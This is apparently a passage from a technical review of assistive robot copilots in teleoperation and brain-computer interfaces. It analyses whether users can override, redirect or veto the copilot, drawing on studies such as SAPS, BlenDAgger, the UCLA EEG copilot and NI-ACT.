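The raw command therefore reaches the motors in full, as it does in hindsight optimization, but here the user commands a position rather than a speed. A velocity copilot that steadily pulls the other way makes the hand keep drifting from where the user wants it, whereas a position correction of limited size can shift the hand only up to that limit. If the scale is small, a user can always move the hand to the other side of the table, but may be unable to hold a peg just beside the hole that the copilot is aiming for.

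To simulate an operator for training, Sha and colleagues recorded less than five minutes of people steering the real robot and built a nearest-neighbour model from the recordings. The model finds recorded commands from situations similar to the current one, picks one at random with a preference for the closest, and replays a short run of the commands that followed. Random disturbances make the simulated operator less predictable. The copilot trains with this operator in simulation, earning 30 points for success and losing 50 for dropping the object or running out of time. It also receives small penalties for large or jerky corrections, tilting the hand and pressing too hard.

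Sixteen people tried the copilot on a real arm. Twelve novices either fitted a gear onto a shaft so that it meshed with the neighbouring gears or inserted a peg into a hole, and four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. Participants succeeded more often with the copilot on all three tasks, by up to 30% on the nut task, and generally finished faster. They also reported less workload and more satisfaction.

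Participants were told to make coarse movements and leave the fine alignment to the copilot. On the insertion tasks, they were told that the copilot would complete the insertion once the hand was near the right place. Users still decided when to grasp the peg. The study did not test whether users who had brought the peg to the hole could then hold it there or take it away.

Sha and colleagues tested in simulation how much the copilot depends on the operator it trained with. They paired it with several other artificial operators and measured progress on each task from 0 to 1. On the nut task, the copilot scored 0.81 with the nearest-neighbour operator it trained with, which scored 0.16 alone. With a neural network that imitated the same kind of recordings, it scored only 0.21, and the network scored 0.03 alone. The copilot also improved the nut-task scores of a delayed operator, a noisy one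 and a near-expert, but it lowered the near-expert's score on the peg task from 0.99 to 0.93.

All these operators were trying to do the same task, so the test covers differences in skill and style but provides no evidence about an operator who wants to put the gear on a different shaft. Differences in skill and style alone cut the score on the nut by three quarters in one case.

### Simulated users who never change their minds

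Hindsight optimization builds the same assumption into its mathematics. Because the method takes the goal as fixed, the robot multiplies together the evidence from every input since the start. A user who steers towards the bottle for two seconds and then decides on the cup must steer equally clearly towards the cup for about two seconds before the robot rates both objects as equally likely. By then the hand may be close to the bottle, and the model treats staying nearby as further evidence that the user wants the bottle.

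Javdani and colleagues came closest to testing changes of goal in a separate gift-wrapping experiment, where the robot stamped boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The robot re-planned as the person moved from box to box, and they spent less time in collision than when the robot committed to a box in advance. But the person and the robot each controlled their own movements, so the robot could obstruct a change of goal but not reverse it.

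A learned copilot has no explicit assumption that the goal is fixed, but training with simulated users can introduce one. In Sha and colleagues' simulation, the operator is always trying to complete the task, the disturbances are always errors, and the copilot earns its reward by succeeding despite them. If a real user notices a crack in the peg and pulls it away from the hole, the movement at first looks much like a disturbance, so the copilot is likely to correct it. The penalty for running out of time also favours finishing the task over waiting when the user hesitates.

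No one has tested this with the residual copilot, whose direct connection limits the harm because a large enough pull should still move the peg away. The same training could do more harm in a copilot like Reddy's, which has no direct connection. A policy trained only with simulated users with one fixed goal could learn to give a low value to every action that serves another goal, and the tolerance test would then exclude what the user wanted.

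Hiding the goal from the copilot helps to prevent it from learning to ignore the user. In Lunar Lander, a copilot that ignored the player would have no way to find the flags. In the assembly tasks, however, the copilot can work out where everything should go from the positions of the objects, so it can earn most of its reward without learning to infer what the user wants. Hiding the goal also only teaches the copilot to infer the user's initial goal. To learn to respond to a change of mind, it would probably need simulated users who switch goals partway through an attempt, with a reward that depends on the later goal.

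Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people behave the same with assistance as they did in the recordings, although they may develop new strategies once a copilot is present. They suggest updating the simulated operator while the system is in use. This update would help only if the recordings included real changes of mind and the training didn't treat them as mistakes.

### Correcting a policy that can't read the user

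*SAPS* sends the user's command to the motors through one of the blending rules described earlier, but never to the vision-language-action model. The user can influence what the model does next only by moving the robot or an object, which changes the camera images. The policy therefore can't learn to discount the user, but it also can't infer what the user wants.

Besides the trials with 13 people, Zhou and colleagues report tests with two operators, one of whom had never controlled a robot. In ten simulated tasks, the researchers either changed the goal from the one used in the policy's training or swapped the positions of objects. The policy alone succeeded in 15.0% of attempts. With the equal blend it succeeded in 92.6%, although the novice operator was active for 10.8% of the time. At half weight, the novice's input made up about a twentieth of the total command, which was enough to decide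 most of the outcomes.

One of the tasks came close to a direct conflict over the goal. In training, the white mug went on the left plate and the yellow mug on the right, and the new task reversed this. The policy never succeeded alone, but with the operator's help it succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts, depending on the arbitration rule. However, the policy had received the new instruction and failed to follow it, so the operator was helping it carry out that instruction. The tests don't show what happens when the user changes goals without changing the instruction, which keeps directing the policy to the old goal.

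How much the user has to do depends on the policy. On another set of simulated tasks, the strong model finished 91.3% of attempted steps without help and 94.9% with a user who was active 13.7% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues used a weaker policy on single tasks, assistance raised success from 45% to 93%, but the user was active about 80% of the time. On a real arm, users were active roughly half to two thirds of the time. Each figure comes from a single operator, who in the simulations used a keyboard with some arbitration rules and a gamepad with another, so small differences between the rules may not mean much.

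In these tests, the system takes the larger of the user's and the policy's gripper commands, and the larger command means closing. Either one can therefore close the gripper, but it opens only if both the user and the policy command it to open. This applies even under Takeover, which otherwise gives the user complete control of the arm. A user could carry the wrong mug anywhere on the table but couldn't release it until the policy also commanded the gripper to open. The other version of *SAPS*, in which the policy can't reverse the user's gripper command for five seconds, doesn't have this problem.

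### Training on blended corrections

It would be better for the policy to learn from a correction than for users to repeat it every day. In the usual method, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over completely when it goes wrong, and the system adds the person's actions to the training data. *BlenDAgger* gives the person's correction a variable weight and combines it with the policy's own action. It sends the result to the arm and stores it as the training example, so the training data partly reflects the policy's own behaviour.

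Because pushing harder also raises the person's share, the person can easily override the policy by force. At maximum input, the policy's share falls below 0.01%, even if the policy is fully confident and agrees with the person. If the person pushes at a fifth of full strength, 60 degrees from the policy's direction, a fully confident policy has a share of about 11%. The angle-based rule in *SAPS* gives the policy 95% at the same angle.

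The share takes a few steps to fall, so the paper also measures how long users need to regain control in a simulated coffee-making task. The robot's motion came close to the command after a median of 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for full takeover and 1.15 seconds for a fixed equal blend. This delay is a useful measure of an override because it is the time the machine takes to start doing what the person commands.

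Blending did not make the corrections less useful for training. After five rounds of corrections by experts, who were also co-authors of the paper, the *BlenDAgger* policy scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger, and put a can away in a cupboard in 70%, compared with 40%. When 14 novices provided the corrections, the blended version did better in three of four comparisons. The novices also finished faster and spent less time intervening with blending, but reported no clear difference in workload.

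In the coffee task, removing the policy's contribution from the training examples gave no benefit. A version of the system that executed the blended action but learned only from the human's part had success rates of 0%, 5% and 23% over three rounds, compared with 8%, 15% and 27% for the version that learned from the blend. Sha and colleagues found something similar with their copilot. A policy trained on assisted demonstrations inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, while one trained on the same number of successful unassisted demonstrations never did.

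These experiments measure success at a task where the person and the policy have the same goal. When their goals differ, part of the correction could be lost from the data. During corrections, the policy supplied half of the command on average with the experts and 57% with the novices. Suppose a confident policy is reaching for a cup, and the user steers 30 degrees to one side, at a fifth of full strength, because they prefer to take it by the handle. The rule gives the policy about 80% of the blend, so the stored example is mostly the approach the user was trying to change. A forceful push would enter the data almost unchanged. The system is therefore more likely to learn from a user who pushes hard because they want a different object than from one with a mild preference about how to pick it up.

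## A brain-controlled cursor and arm with an AI copilot

People who can't hold a joystick may still be able to control a cursor or a robot arm through a brain-computer interface. Electrodes record their brain activity, and a decoder, usually a learned model, estimates the movement they intend. For some users, this noisy signal is also their only way to object to what the copilot does.

### Assistance that grows near the object

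*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes an early system of this kind, tried by two people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who had electrodes implanted in their brains. The decoder produced four numbers: the speed of the robot's hand in three directions and the speed at which it opened or closed. The system used a camera and a library of 3D models to recognise objects on the table. The library also stored suitable grasps for each object.

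Every grasp had a cone-shaped zone that widened away from the object, along the direction from which the hand should approach. The cone was 25 cm long in the experiments that Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) report in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*. Outside it, the user alone moved the hand. Once the hand entered a cone, the copilot assumed that the user wanted that object and began to blend in its own movement. Downey and colleagues write α for the user's share, so the copilot's share is 1 − α, which works out as

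1 / (1 + e^(11.6D − 6.9))

where D is the distance left to go, falling from 1 at the wide end of the cone to 0 at the grasp position.

The copilot's share was therefore about 1% at the wide end, 75% halfway along and 99.9% at the grasp position. If the user and copilot command the same speed, the copilot's share passes the reversal threshold of one half about 15 cm from the grasp position, and from there the user can't back out by commanding the opposite direction. To let the user break away, Muelling and colleagues increased the user's share when the user's command differed greatly from the copilot's, and leaving the cone restored full control. Downey and colleagues have a video of one participant moving away from the wrong object after the copilot had selected it, but they don't say how often he had to do this or how long it took.

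The user also decided whether to grasp. Inside the cone, the copilot held the hand open and blocked any command to close it until the hand was in position. The user could refuse a grasp by not closing the hand, but couldn't force one that the copilot classified as badly aligned. After the grasp, the user again moved the arm without the copilot's help. A filter blocked brief commands to open the hand so that noise wouldn't make it drop the object. To let go, the user had to sustain the command.

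One participant moved a cube across the table and onto a box in 78% of attempts with assistance and 22% without. The other succeeded in 46% of attempts with assistance and never without it. In his next test, with two cubes 10 cm apart, the experimenters told him which cube to lift but didn't give the robot this information. He lifted the right one in 22 of 24 attempts with assistance and 11 of 24 without.

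In all 13 failures without assistance, he either pushed the cube out of reach or ran out of time. With assistance, he failed twice, once by lifting the wrong cube, which had never happened when he steered alone. In a similar test by Muelling and colleagues, always with assistance, he lifted the right block in 32 of 36 attempts, and a wrong prediction by the copilot caused one of the four failures. Assistance introduced a new kind of error, but it was rare and caused far fewer failures than assistance prevented.

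Downey and colleagues contrast their design with one by Katyal and colleagues, in which the arm grasped an object automatically as soon as the hand came near it. The user couldn't abort the grasp. Only one object was present, so the arm couldn't pick up the wrong one.

### Reading four movements from the scalp

Implanted electrodes require brain surgery. Johannes Lee, Sangjoon Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to get useful control without it by recording brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes in a cap. They published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Their 2024 preprint of the study, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, describes the method.

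Three of the four participants were able-bodied, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. He tried to move his left leg to send the cursor left, his right leg to send it right, and both legs to send it up. He kept still to send it down. The able-bodied participants actually moved their hands and feet. Lee and colleagues also tested two other people with spinal cord injuries, but neither continued because the decoder couldn't tell their attempted leg movements apart well enough. The results therefore apply to people whose signals suit this decoder.

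Twenty times a second, a neural network processes the latest second of EEG. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then turns the network's output into a velocity. The filter adapts during use because EEG signals drift.

EEG also picks up eye movements. People look where they want the cursor to go, so a decoder could appear to read intended movements when it was actually following the eyes. Lee and colleagues trained their decoder on a task that broke the link between where users looked and which movement they attempted. If the words "left leg" appeared at the upper right of the screen, for example, trying to move the left leg sent the cursor there. After training, the network's internal signals predicted the target's position no better than guessing. A user overriding the copilot to steer to the cup should therefore be able to glance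 at the bottle without sending the cursor there.

All four signals are directions, and none means grasp, release, stop or cancel. For the paralysed participant, even keeping still was a command to move down.

### The cursor copilot

In the cursor task, a target 2.3 cm across appeared at one of eight places around a circle. The participant had 24 seconds to move the cursor onto it and hold it there for half a second. Between attempts, the participant returned the cursor to the centre, which made nine possible targets.

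The copilot received the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but not the correct target. It used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of the movement so far, to give each of the nine targets a "charge" between 0 and 1. A charged target attracts the cursor, with a force modelled on static electricity. The pull grows roughly in inverse proportion to the distance, until the cursor is almost on the target. The copilot's velocity is the sum of the nine pulls, and the cursor moves at

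0.6 × decoded velocity + 0.3 × copilot's velocity

The weights give the user twice the copilot's influence only when the two velocities are equal. If the copilot has charged the wrong target, the user can escape by steering directly away from it, as long as the copilot's velocity is less than twice the decoded velocity. Escaping is easiest far from the target and hardest close to it.

Training with real people would have taken too long, so Lee and colleagues wrote a simulated user. It aimed at the correct target but took 300 to 600 milliseconds to change direction, and often veered off at an angle while doing so. They also added random noise throughout. They trained the copilot by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the cursor moved closer to the correct target and penalizing it when the cursor moved away.

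Like the simulated operator in Sha and colleagues' assembly tasks, this one kept one goal throughout each attempt. Lee and colleagues also lengthened the hold to two seconds during training, to encourage the copilot to keep the cursor near the target after reaching it. A real user who changed their mind at the target would therefore have to work against the copilot where its pull is strongest and where it has learned to keep the cursor.

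With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute as he did alone, and the able-bodied participants hit 2.1 times as many. These are the journal's figures, as given in the publisher's press release in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. According to the preprint, the copilot helped mainly with settling on the target once the cursor had touched it, and did not significantly reduce the time to the first touch.

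A high hit rate doesn't prove that the user chose the target. Only the correct target counted, so the only penalty for resting on a wrong one was lost time. At the decoder's top speed of 5.84 cm per second, a cursor that ignored the brain signal and visited all eight targets in turn, pausing for half a second on each, would finish in about 13 seconds. Whichever target was correct, the cursor would hit it within the time limit, after about seven seconds on average.

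The cursor's path is better evidence. In the preprint, the average paths with the copilot ran fairly straight to each of the eight targets and were significantly more direct than without it. A copilot that used neither the brain signal nor information about which target was correct could start towards the right one only about one time in eight. The user's signal must therefore have determined the direction in most attempts, although the copilot provided much of the control at the end.

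### The arm copilot

The second copilot worked differently. It never steered the robot arm across the table. The decoded brain signal alone moved the arm horizontally, at up to 5 cm per second, and the system set the height. A camera and an object-detection model found four coloured blocks and four crosses on the table, and the copilot then followed a simple rule:

1. If the empty hand comes within 2.54 cm (one inch) of the detected centre of a block, pick the block up.
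2. If the hand is holding a block and comes within 2.54 cm of an empty cross, or of the place the block came from, put the block down there.
3. After each pick or place, wait at least five seconds before starting another.

Without the copilot, the participant had to trigger each reach by keeping the hand within a 6 cm radius for four seconds. The arm then reached down at the hand's average position over that time, whether or not there was a block underneath.

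The paired task involved one randomly chosen block and one randomly chosen cross. Participants had 40 seconds of movement to pick up the block and another 40 to place it. Picking up a wrong block or using a wrong cross counted as failure. Lee and colleagues' supplement to the journal article gives the number of successes:

| Participant | Attempts in each condition | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
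|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 32 | 0 | 10 (31%) |
| First able-bodied participant | 32 | 10 (31%) | 25 (78%) |
| Second able-bodied participant | 16 | 3 (19%) | 8 (50%) |
| Third able-bodied participant | 32 | 12 (38%) | 30 (94%) |

Every participant did much better with the copilot. The paralysed participant went from never succeeding to succeeding in almost a third of his attempts, so he could do the task with the copilot, but not reliably.

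The comparison changed two things. The copilot used the camera to decide exactly where the hand should go down, and it started the grasp without waiting for the user to hover. The first change may account for much of the improvement, since hovering accurately over a block 2.9 cm wide is very hard with a noisy signal. A third condition could have separated the two, for example by requiring the user to stay near a detected block for one second before the arm picked it up. Without it, there is no way to know how much of the benefit came from taking the decision to grasp away from the user.

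### Whether the user chose the blocks

The rule for picking up blocks uses only the positions of the hand, the blocks and the crosses, and which crosses are occupied. It does not use the prompt, so the copilot would pick up a wrong block as readily as the right one. The participant therefore had to make the correct choice.

Because the prompts were random, this can be checked with arithmetic. Four blocks and four crosses make 16 combinations. If the arm's movements were unrelated to the prompt, it would complete the right combination in at most one attempt in 16 on average, or two in 32. The paralysed participant succeeded in ten of the 32 attempts. If each prompt was an independent random choice, luck would produce a result that good about once in 60,000 experiments.

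This is strong but indirect evidence that his brain signal influenced which block the arm picked up and where it went. Lee and colleagues describe conditions with and without the copilot, but not the direct test, which would remove the brain signal or replace it with a random one. This omission matters less for the arm than for the cursor, because the arm copilot could not move the arm across the table by itself.

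The participants also did a longer task with all four blocks. The researchers scattered the crosses, dropped the blocks on the table and gave the participant a random list of which block to put on which cross, and in what order. The paralysed participant did seven of these sequences, and the others did 15, 10 and 10. An arm that placed the blocks at random, one block per cross and in a random order, would on average match all four pairs once in 24 sequences, and would also get the order right once in 576.

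Lee and colleagues measured mistakes along the way using the Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn what the participant did into what the list asked for. A perfect sequence has eight actions, four picks and four places, and a distance of 0. Suppose a participant picks up the red block by mistake, puts it back and then follows the list perfectly. All the blocks end up in the right places, but the distance is 2 because of the two extra actions.

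The edit distance is useful for studying overrides because it includes mistakes that the user later repaired, which a check of the final positions would miss. However, it doesn't distinguish the causes of these mistakes. An unwanted grasp adds the same amount whether the decoder misread the user's brain signals, the copilot grasped a block the user was only passing, or the user steered to the wrong block.

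*AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli School of Engineering, 2025) reports that the paralysed participant finished the arm task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete it without. The supplement lists attempts without the copilot only for the paired task, so his failure without it seems to refer to his 32 failed attempts with a single block. He probably couldn't have moved four blocks alone either, but the supplement lists no unassisted four-block attempt to compare with the six and a half minutes.

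### When the copilot picked up the wrong block

In four of the paralysed participant's seven sequences, Lee and colleagues used an earlier version of the rule. To trigger an action, the hand had to be within 2.54 cm of a block or cross, and that block or cross also had to have the highest score on a measure combining its distance from the hand with the angle between the user's decoded movement and the direction to it. The arm was also slightly slower in those sequences.

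Twice, the hand entered the circle around a cross but the arm failed to place the block, and the supplement lists delays of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Another time, the arm picked up a wrong block instead of the correct next one, with a recorded time difference of 5.3 seconds. Lee and colleagues left these errors in the results because including them could only make performance look worse.

The scoring rule takes the user's direction into account, but the decoded direction is noisy from moment to moment, while the hand's position is the result of many seconds of steering. Bringing the hand over the right block was the clearest way this participant could indicate a choice, and under the scoring rule a brief wobble in direction could override it. The simpler rule doesn't favor any block over the others, so it can't overrule the user in this way.

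### Avoiding, cancelling and undoing a grasp

With the simpler rule, the user has full control over where the hand goes but little over whether it grasps. The arm acts as soon as the hand enters a circle, so a momentary error near a block can start a grasp. In the hovering condition, a user over the wrong block had up to four seconds to move away.

The user can avoid an unwanted block by steering around it. In the paired task, neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, leaving at least 7 cm between their circles. In the longer task, the researchers moved any block that landed within about 5 cm of another block or cross. Each circle is about 5 cm wide, so two blocks at that distance have no gap between their circles, and a user who wants to reach something behind them has to go around both.

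Lee and colleagues describe no command for stopping the arm once it starts to reach down. The participant can undo a grasp only afterwards, by putting the block back where it came from. The five-second wait also prevents the copilot from putting the block straight back down after a pick, while the hand is still over the block's starting place.

The wait delays a user who does want to put the block back. They must keep the hand close to the starting place, or return to it, until five seconds have passed. After the arm puts the block down, another five seconds must pass before it can pick up the right one. A wrong grasp therefore delays the user by at least ten seconds, plus the time the arm takes to pick the block up and put it down. If the user stays over the same spot, the rule makes the arm pick up the block again.

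In the longer task, participants were told to return any block they had picked up out of order, or to place it on its own cross if returning it was too difficult. Picking up a wooden block by mistake is unlikely to damage it, but if the hand had closed on a full paper cup or someone's glasses, it might have spilled the drink or broken the glasses before the participant could put them back.

Lee and colleagues' system divides control in almost the opposite way from the system with implanted electrodes. In Lee and colleagues' system, the user controls the hand's position until the last inch, and the copilot closes the hand. In the implanted system, the copilot has nearly all the control over the hand's position close to an object, but the user has to give the command to close the hand. The implanted system protects better against an unwanted grasp, because a user who notices the mistake can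 prevent the grasp by not giving the command.

It also needs a separate signal for closing the hand, and more signals are harder to decode from EEG. Lee and colleagues count it as an advantage that their participants didn't need an extra "click" signal for this reason. A cancel command might not need a new signal, though. The participant isn't steering while the arm reaches down, so the system could treat steady movement away from the block as a veto. Because the signals are so noisy, it would sometimes cancel a grasp that the user wanted, and designers would have to test whether the veto is worth those errors.

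### The case for the copilot

The paralysed participant never completed the task with the version of the arm that left every decision to him. Jonathan Kao, who led the study, told UCLA Samueli that the aim is for people with movement disorders to "regain some independence for everyday tasks", and to avoid the risks of surgery. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Sangjoon Lee argues that a wearable system of this kind could let people do tasks by themselves that they now need caregivers for. Someone who depends on a caregiver to move a cup also has to accept another person's timing and mistakes, so an arm that sometimes grasps the wrong thing could still give them more control.

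Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University of Elche who was not part of the study, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the copilot reduces mental effort "without taking control away from the user". This fits the choice of block, but not the decision to grasp it. He also cautions that the study had one patient and no control group, and that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The lack of a control group matters less here, because each participant did the paired task both with and without the copilot. Having only one patient is more serious, because he was paralysed from the waist down, whereas many of the people who most need a robot arm can't use their own arms and so couldn't stop it by hand.

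Lee and colleagues expect future copilots to do more, including steering the arm towards objects, and they acknowledge that such assistance can reduce the user's autonomy and cause frustration. In one of their examples, a copilot detects a cup and, because people usually pick up cups to drink, interprets a command as simple as "move forward" to mean that the user wants a drink. Such a copilot would favour one goal before the user sent any signal. In the experiments, the prompts were random and neither copilot started with a bias towards any target or block, so they never tested whether a user could overrule a copilot that had one. Someone who wanted to push the cup aside to reach a book would have to do so with the same four noisy signals.

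## Swapping the brain signal to see whether the robot follows it

The EEG experiments give only indirect evidence that the user's brain signal chose the block. A more direct test is to keep the scene and robot the same, replace the brain signal with one from a trial with a different goal, and check whether the robot goes somewhere else. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *NI-ACT* with a simulated robot arm and brain recordings from monkeys.

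In this system, the brain signal indicates only the direction of the target. A learned policy finds the object in the camera images, reaches for it, grasps it and lifts it. A policy this capable can seem to follow the brain signal when it doesn't. If there is only one cup on the table, the robot may pick it up regardless of the signal, and the experimenters will count the trial as a success.

### When the scene gives the goal away

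Robots that take written instructions often have this problem. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that learned from camera images alone. On 24 test tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a version that also received instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the instructions added little.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used simulated scenes that each contained six objects, including the usual target, and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. Depending on the policy, the robot still went for the usual target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named object in only 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the four policies also ran on a real arm, where they went for the newly named object in 10.8% and 4.2% of trials.

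A simple classifier could recover the newly named object from the policies' internal activity, so the policies had processed the new instruction even though the arm went elsewhere. The same could happen with a brain signal, so an accurate decoder is not evidence that the user controls the robot.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) attributes such failures to biased training data, from which a policy learns to repeat familiar behaviour in familiar scenes. Results from *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark whose scenes don't reveal the target, fit this explanation. On this benchmark, a version of π0.5, one of the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, lifted a newly named object in 53% of trials, about as often as it lifted the original target under the original instruction (48%).

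### Three cubes and a recorded signal

Li and colleagues designed their scenes so that the policy would need the brain signal. Each scene has three coloured cubes, placed at least 90 degrees apart in three of seven possible directions around the centre of the workspace. A scripted controller demonstrated each of 69 layouts three times, once with each cube as the target, which gave the policy 207 demonstrations to learn from. The same starting image therefore leads to three different movements, so a policy that ignores the brain signal can pick the right cube only one time in three.

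The brain signals came from existing recordings of monkeys reaching for targets. For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used one monkey's recordings from 182 neural units in the motor and premotor cortex. A neural network, the encoder, turns one second of this activity into 128 numbers. It can also estimate which of seven directions the monkey was reaching in, and was right in 90.6% of 449 trials it had not trained on, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing.

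Li and colleagues then paired each robot demonstration with a recording of a reach in the same direction. The monkey never saw the robot, so the two share only the direction. The policy receives the brain signal, two camera views and the positions of the arm's joints, but not the cube positions or a label for the target. The tests used new layouts and recordings from outside the training set.

### Switching off the style variable

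The policy is an action chunking transformer (ACT), a design from *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) that predicts a short sequence of movements at a time. People do the same task in different ways, so during training a second network compresses each demonstrated movement into a "style variable", which the policy receives as an extra input. With three cubes on the table, this variable could encode which cube the demonstrator was reaching for.

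Li and colleagues switched off ACT's style variable. They were concerned that the policy could choose a cube by drawing a random value of this variable, which would make the brain signal only one of several influences on the choice. Standard ACT always sets the variable to zero during testing, so this could not happen then. The risk is in training, where a policy that gets the target from the style variable is under less pressure to learn it from the brain signal.

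The risk was probably small. *The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) re-examined ACT on its original simulated tasks and found that the variable hardly helped the policy to reproduce the demonstrations. Kang also made demonstrations in which a hidden coin flip decided whether the robot handed over a cube high or low. Even then, the variable helped little at ACT's standard setting, and became useful only after Kang removed or greatly reduced a penalty on the information it carries. Switching the variable off may therefore have changed the robot's behaviour very little, but it rules out one alternative explanation of the results.

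### What happened when the signal changed

In the first 30 test scenes, the robot received a recording that matched the target. It lifted the right cube 27 times (90%, 95% confidence interval 74% to 97%) and never lifted a wrong one. Li and colleagues then repeated the scenes with recordings of reaches in other directions, and the robot never lifted the original target.

The fall from 27 to 0 is less informative than it looks. Only three of the seven directions contain a cube, and in 14 of the 30 scenes the new signal pointed at an empty part of the table. In those scenes, the robot would fail whether it followed the unexpected signal or was merely disrupted by it.

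In the other 16 scenes, the new signal pointed at another cube. The robot followed it in 13 of them and lifted nothing in the other three. A robot picking one of the three cubes at random in each scene would match the signal 13 or more times in only about one in 8,600 experiments, assuming the scenes are independent. The signal therefore did more than start the movement. With only 16 scenes, the result is still compatible with the robot going to the original cube in up to about a fifth of cases.

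A larger test with 132 scenes compared signals from two brain areas. The primary motor cortex (M1) is closely tied to the movement in progress, while the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) also represents where the reach will end. The monkey in these recordings often had to reach around a barrier, so its hand did not always move towards the target at first. The table shows how many times the robot lifted each cube.

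| Source of the signal | Matching signal: target cube | Matching signal: wrong cube | Swapped signal: original target | Swapped signal: another cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, in the second after the cue to move | 56 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| M1, around the start of movement | 70 | 0 | 3 | 32 |
| PMd, around the start of movement | 102 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Both areas, around the start of movement | 108 | 0 | 1 | 45 |

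With signals from PMd, swapping cut the number of times the robot lifted the original target from 102 to 1 and raised the number of times it lifted another cube from 1 to 43. If Li and colleagues drew the new directions evenly from the remaining six, about 44 of the 132 would have contained another cube, so the robot probably followed the signal nearly every time there was a cube to lift in the new direction. This estimate is rough because 16 scenes in the first test had a cube in the new direction, whereas an even draw would give ten.

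The 11 times the robot still lifted the original target came from the least accurate encoder, which misread the direction in 23% of its test trials. Some misreadings would have pointed back at the original cube by chance. The comparison of areas comes from one recording session with one monkey, so it may not hold for others. The basic result did hold in a second monkey. Swapping the signal reduced the scenes in which the robot approached the intended cube from 29 or 30 out of 30 to between 2 and 4.

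These results show that the signal decides between goals when the policy has no reason to prefer one over another. Each cube was the target equally often in every layout, so the policy had no learned preference for the signal to overcome. Someone overriding a copilot usually faces a policy that does have one, as in Jiang and colleagues' test, where the new instructions named one object while the policy strongly favoured another. To find out whether a brain signal would work better than instructions in that situation, one could train the same policy with the red cube as the target in nine demonstrations out of ten, then swap in signals for the blue one.

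### How often the robot completes the grasp

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of passing the signal to the policy. The first passes all 128 numbers from the encoder. The second passes a one-hot code, seven digits with a 1 for the decoded direction and 0 for the others. The third passes the direction as a point on a circle. Over the 132 scenes, the robot lifted the right cube at these rates:

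| Signal passed to the policy | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 numbers | 107 | 81.1% | 73.5% to 86.8% |
| One-hot direction | 91 | 68.9% | 60.6% to 76.2% |
| Point on a circle | 86 | 65.2% | 56.7% to 72.7% |

The first two intervals overlap, but both versions ran on the same scenes with the same recordings, so a paired comparison is more sensitive. The full signal succeeded in 23 scenes where the one-hot code failed, and the reverse happened in 7 (p = 0.005). Neither version lifted a wrong cube, so the difference was in how often the robot completed the grasp.

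The size of the gap is uncertain. When Li and colleagues drew new recordings for the first 30 scenes, the full signal's lead fell from six scenes to two, and a third draw also gave two. They also trained each policy only once. In Kang's experiments with the original ACT code, the success rates of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points after 10,000 training steps. A gap of 12 points between two single runs could therefore be partly due to chance variation in training, which the confidence intervals don't include.

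Li and colleagues also tested whether the full signal tells the robot anything more than a direction. They replaced each recording's 128 numbers with the average for its decoded direction, which removes everything specific to that recording except the direction. The robot did just as well, succeeding in 83 of 102 scenes, compared with 80 for the original numbers. This suggests that the policy benefits from the signal's format, but that the useful content is still one of seven directions. A user can't use it to ask for a gentler grip or to have the robot take a cup by its handle.

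### A goal read once

The system reads the brain signal once, before the arm moves. For up to 23 seconds, the policy makes a new plan from fresh camera images about every half second, but it reuses the same signal each time. The signal can therefore select a cube at the start but cannot redirect or stop the arm afterwards. The EEG participants, by contrast, could keep steering until the hand was an inch from a block.

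Brain signals are noisy, and holding the first reading prevents a later, momentary misreading from jerking the arm off course. But if the first reading is wrong, as it was in 9.4% of the main encoder's test trials, the robot moves in the wrong direction until the attempt ends, and the user can't correct it even if they see it happening.

A user may also change their mind. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* tracked monkeys' plans from moment to moment before they moved. When two targets offered the same reward, the animals sometimes revised their choice, which they almost never did with only one option. A system that reads the signal just before such a revision would carry out a plan the user has since dropped.

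The obvious remedy is to keep reading the brain signal, but this brings back the noise. At the same error rate, a system that took a new reading every half second would make about two mistakes in ten seconds. It could change course only when two successive readings agreed on a new direction. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the directions, both readings would be wrong and agree in about one pair in 700. In practice, one-second windows taken every half second overlap, so errors would tend to repeat. Waiting for the second reading would also delay every genuine correction by half a second.

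No person took part in the experiment, and the monkeys received no feedback from the robot. The swaps therefore imitate a user with a different goal, but not one who watches the arm go wrong and objects. An objecting user's brain activity might be quite different from a monkey's at the start of a planned reach, and the encoder might not recognise it.

### Swapping the signal in mid-movement

Li and colleagues propose a study with participants who can change their goal during an attempt. Much of the groundwork can be done without participants, by swapping the recording while the arm is moving. The robot would set off towards the red cube, and the signal would then change to one that indicates the blue cube.

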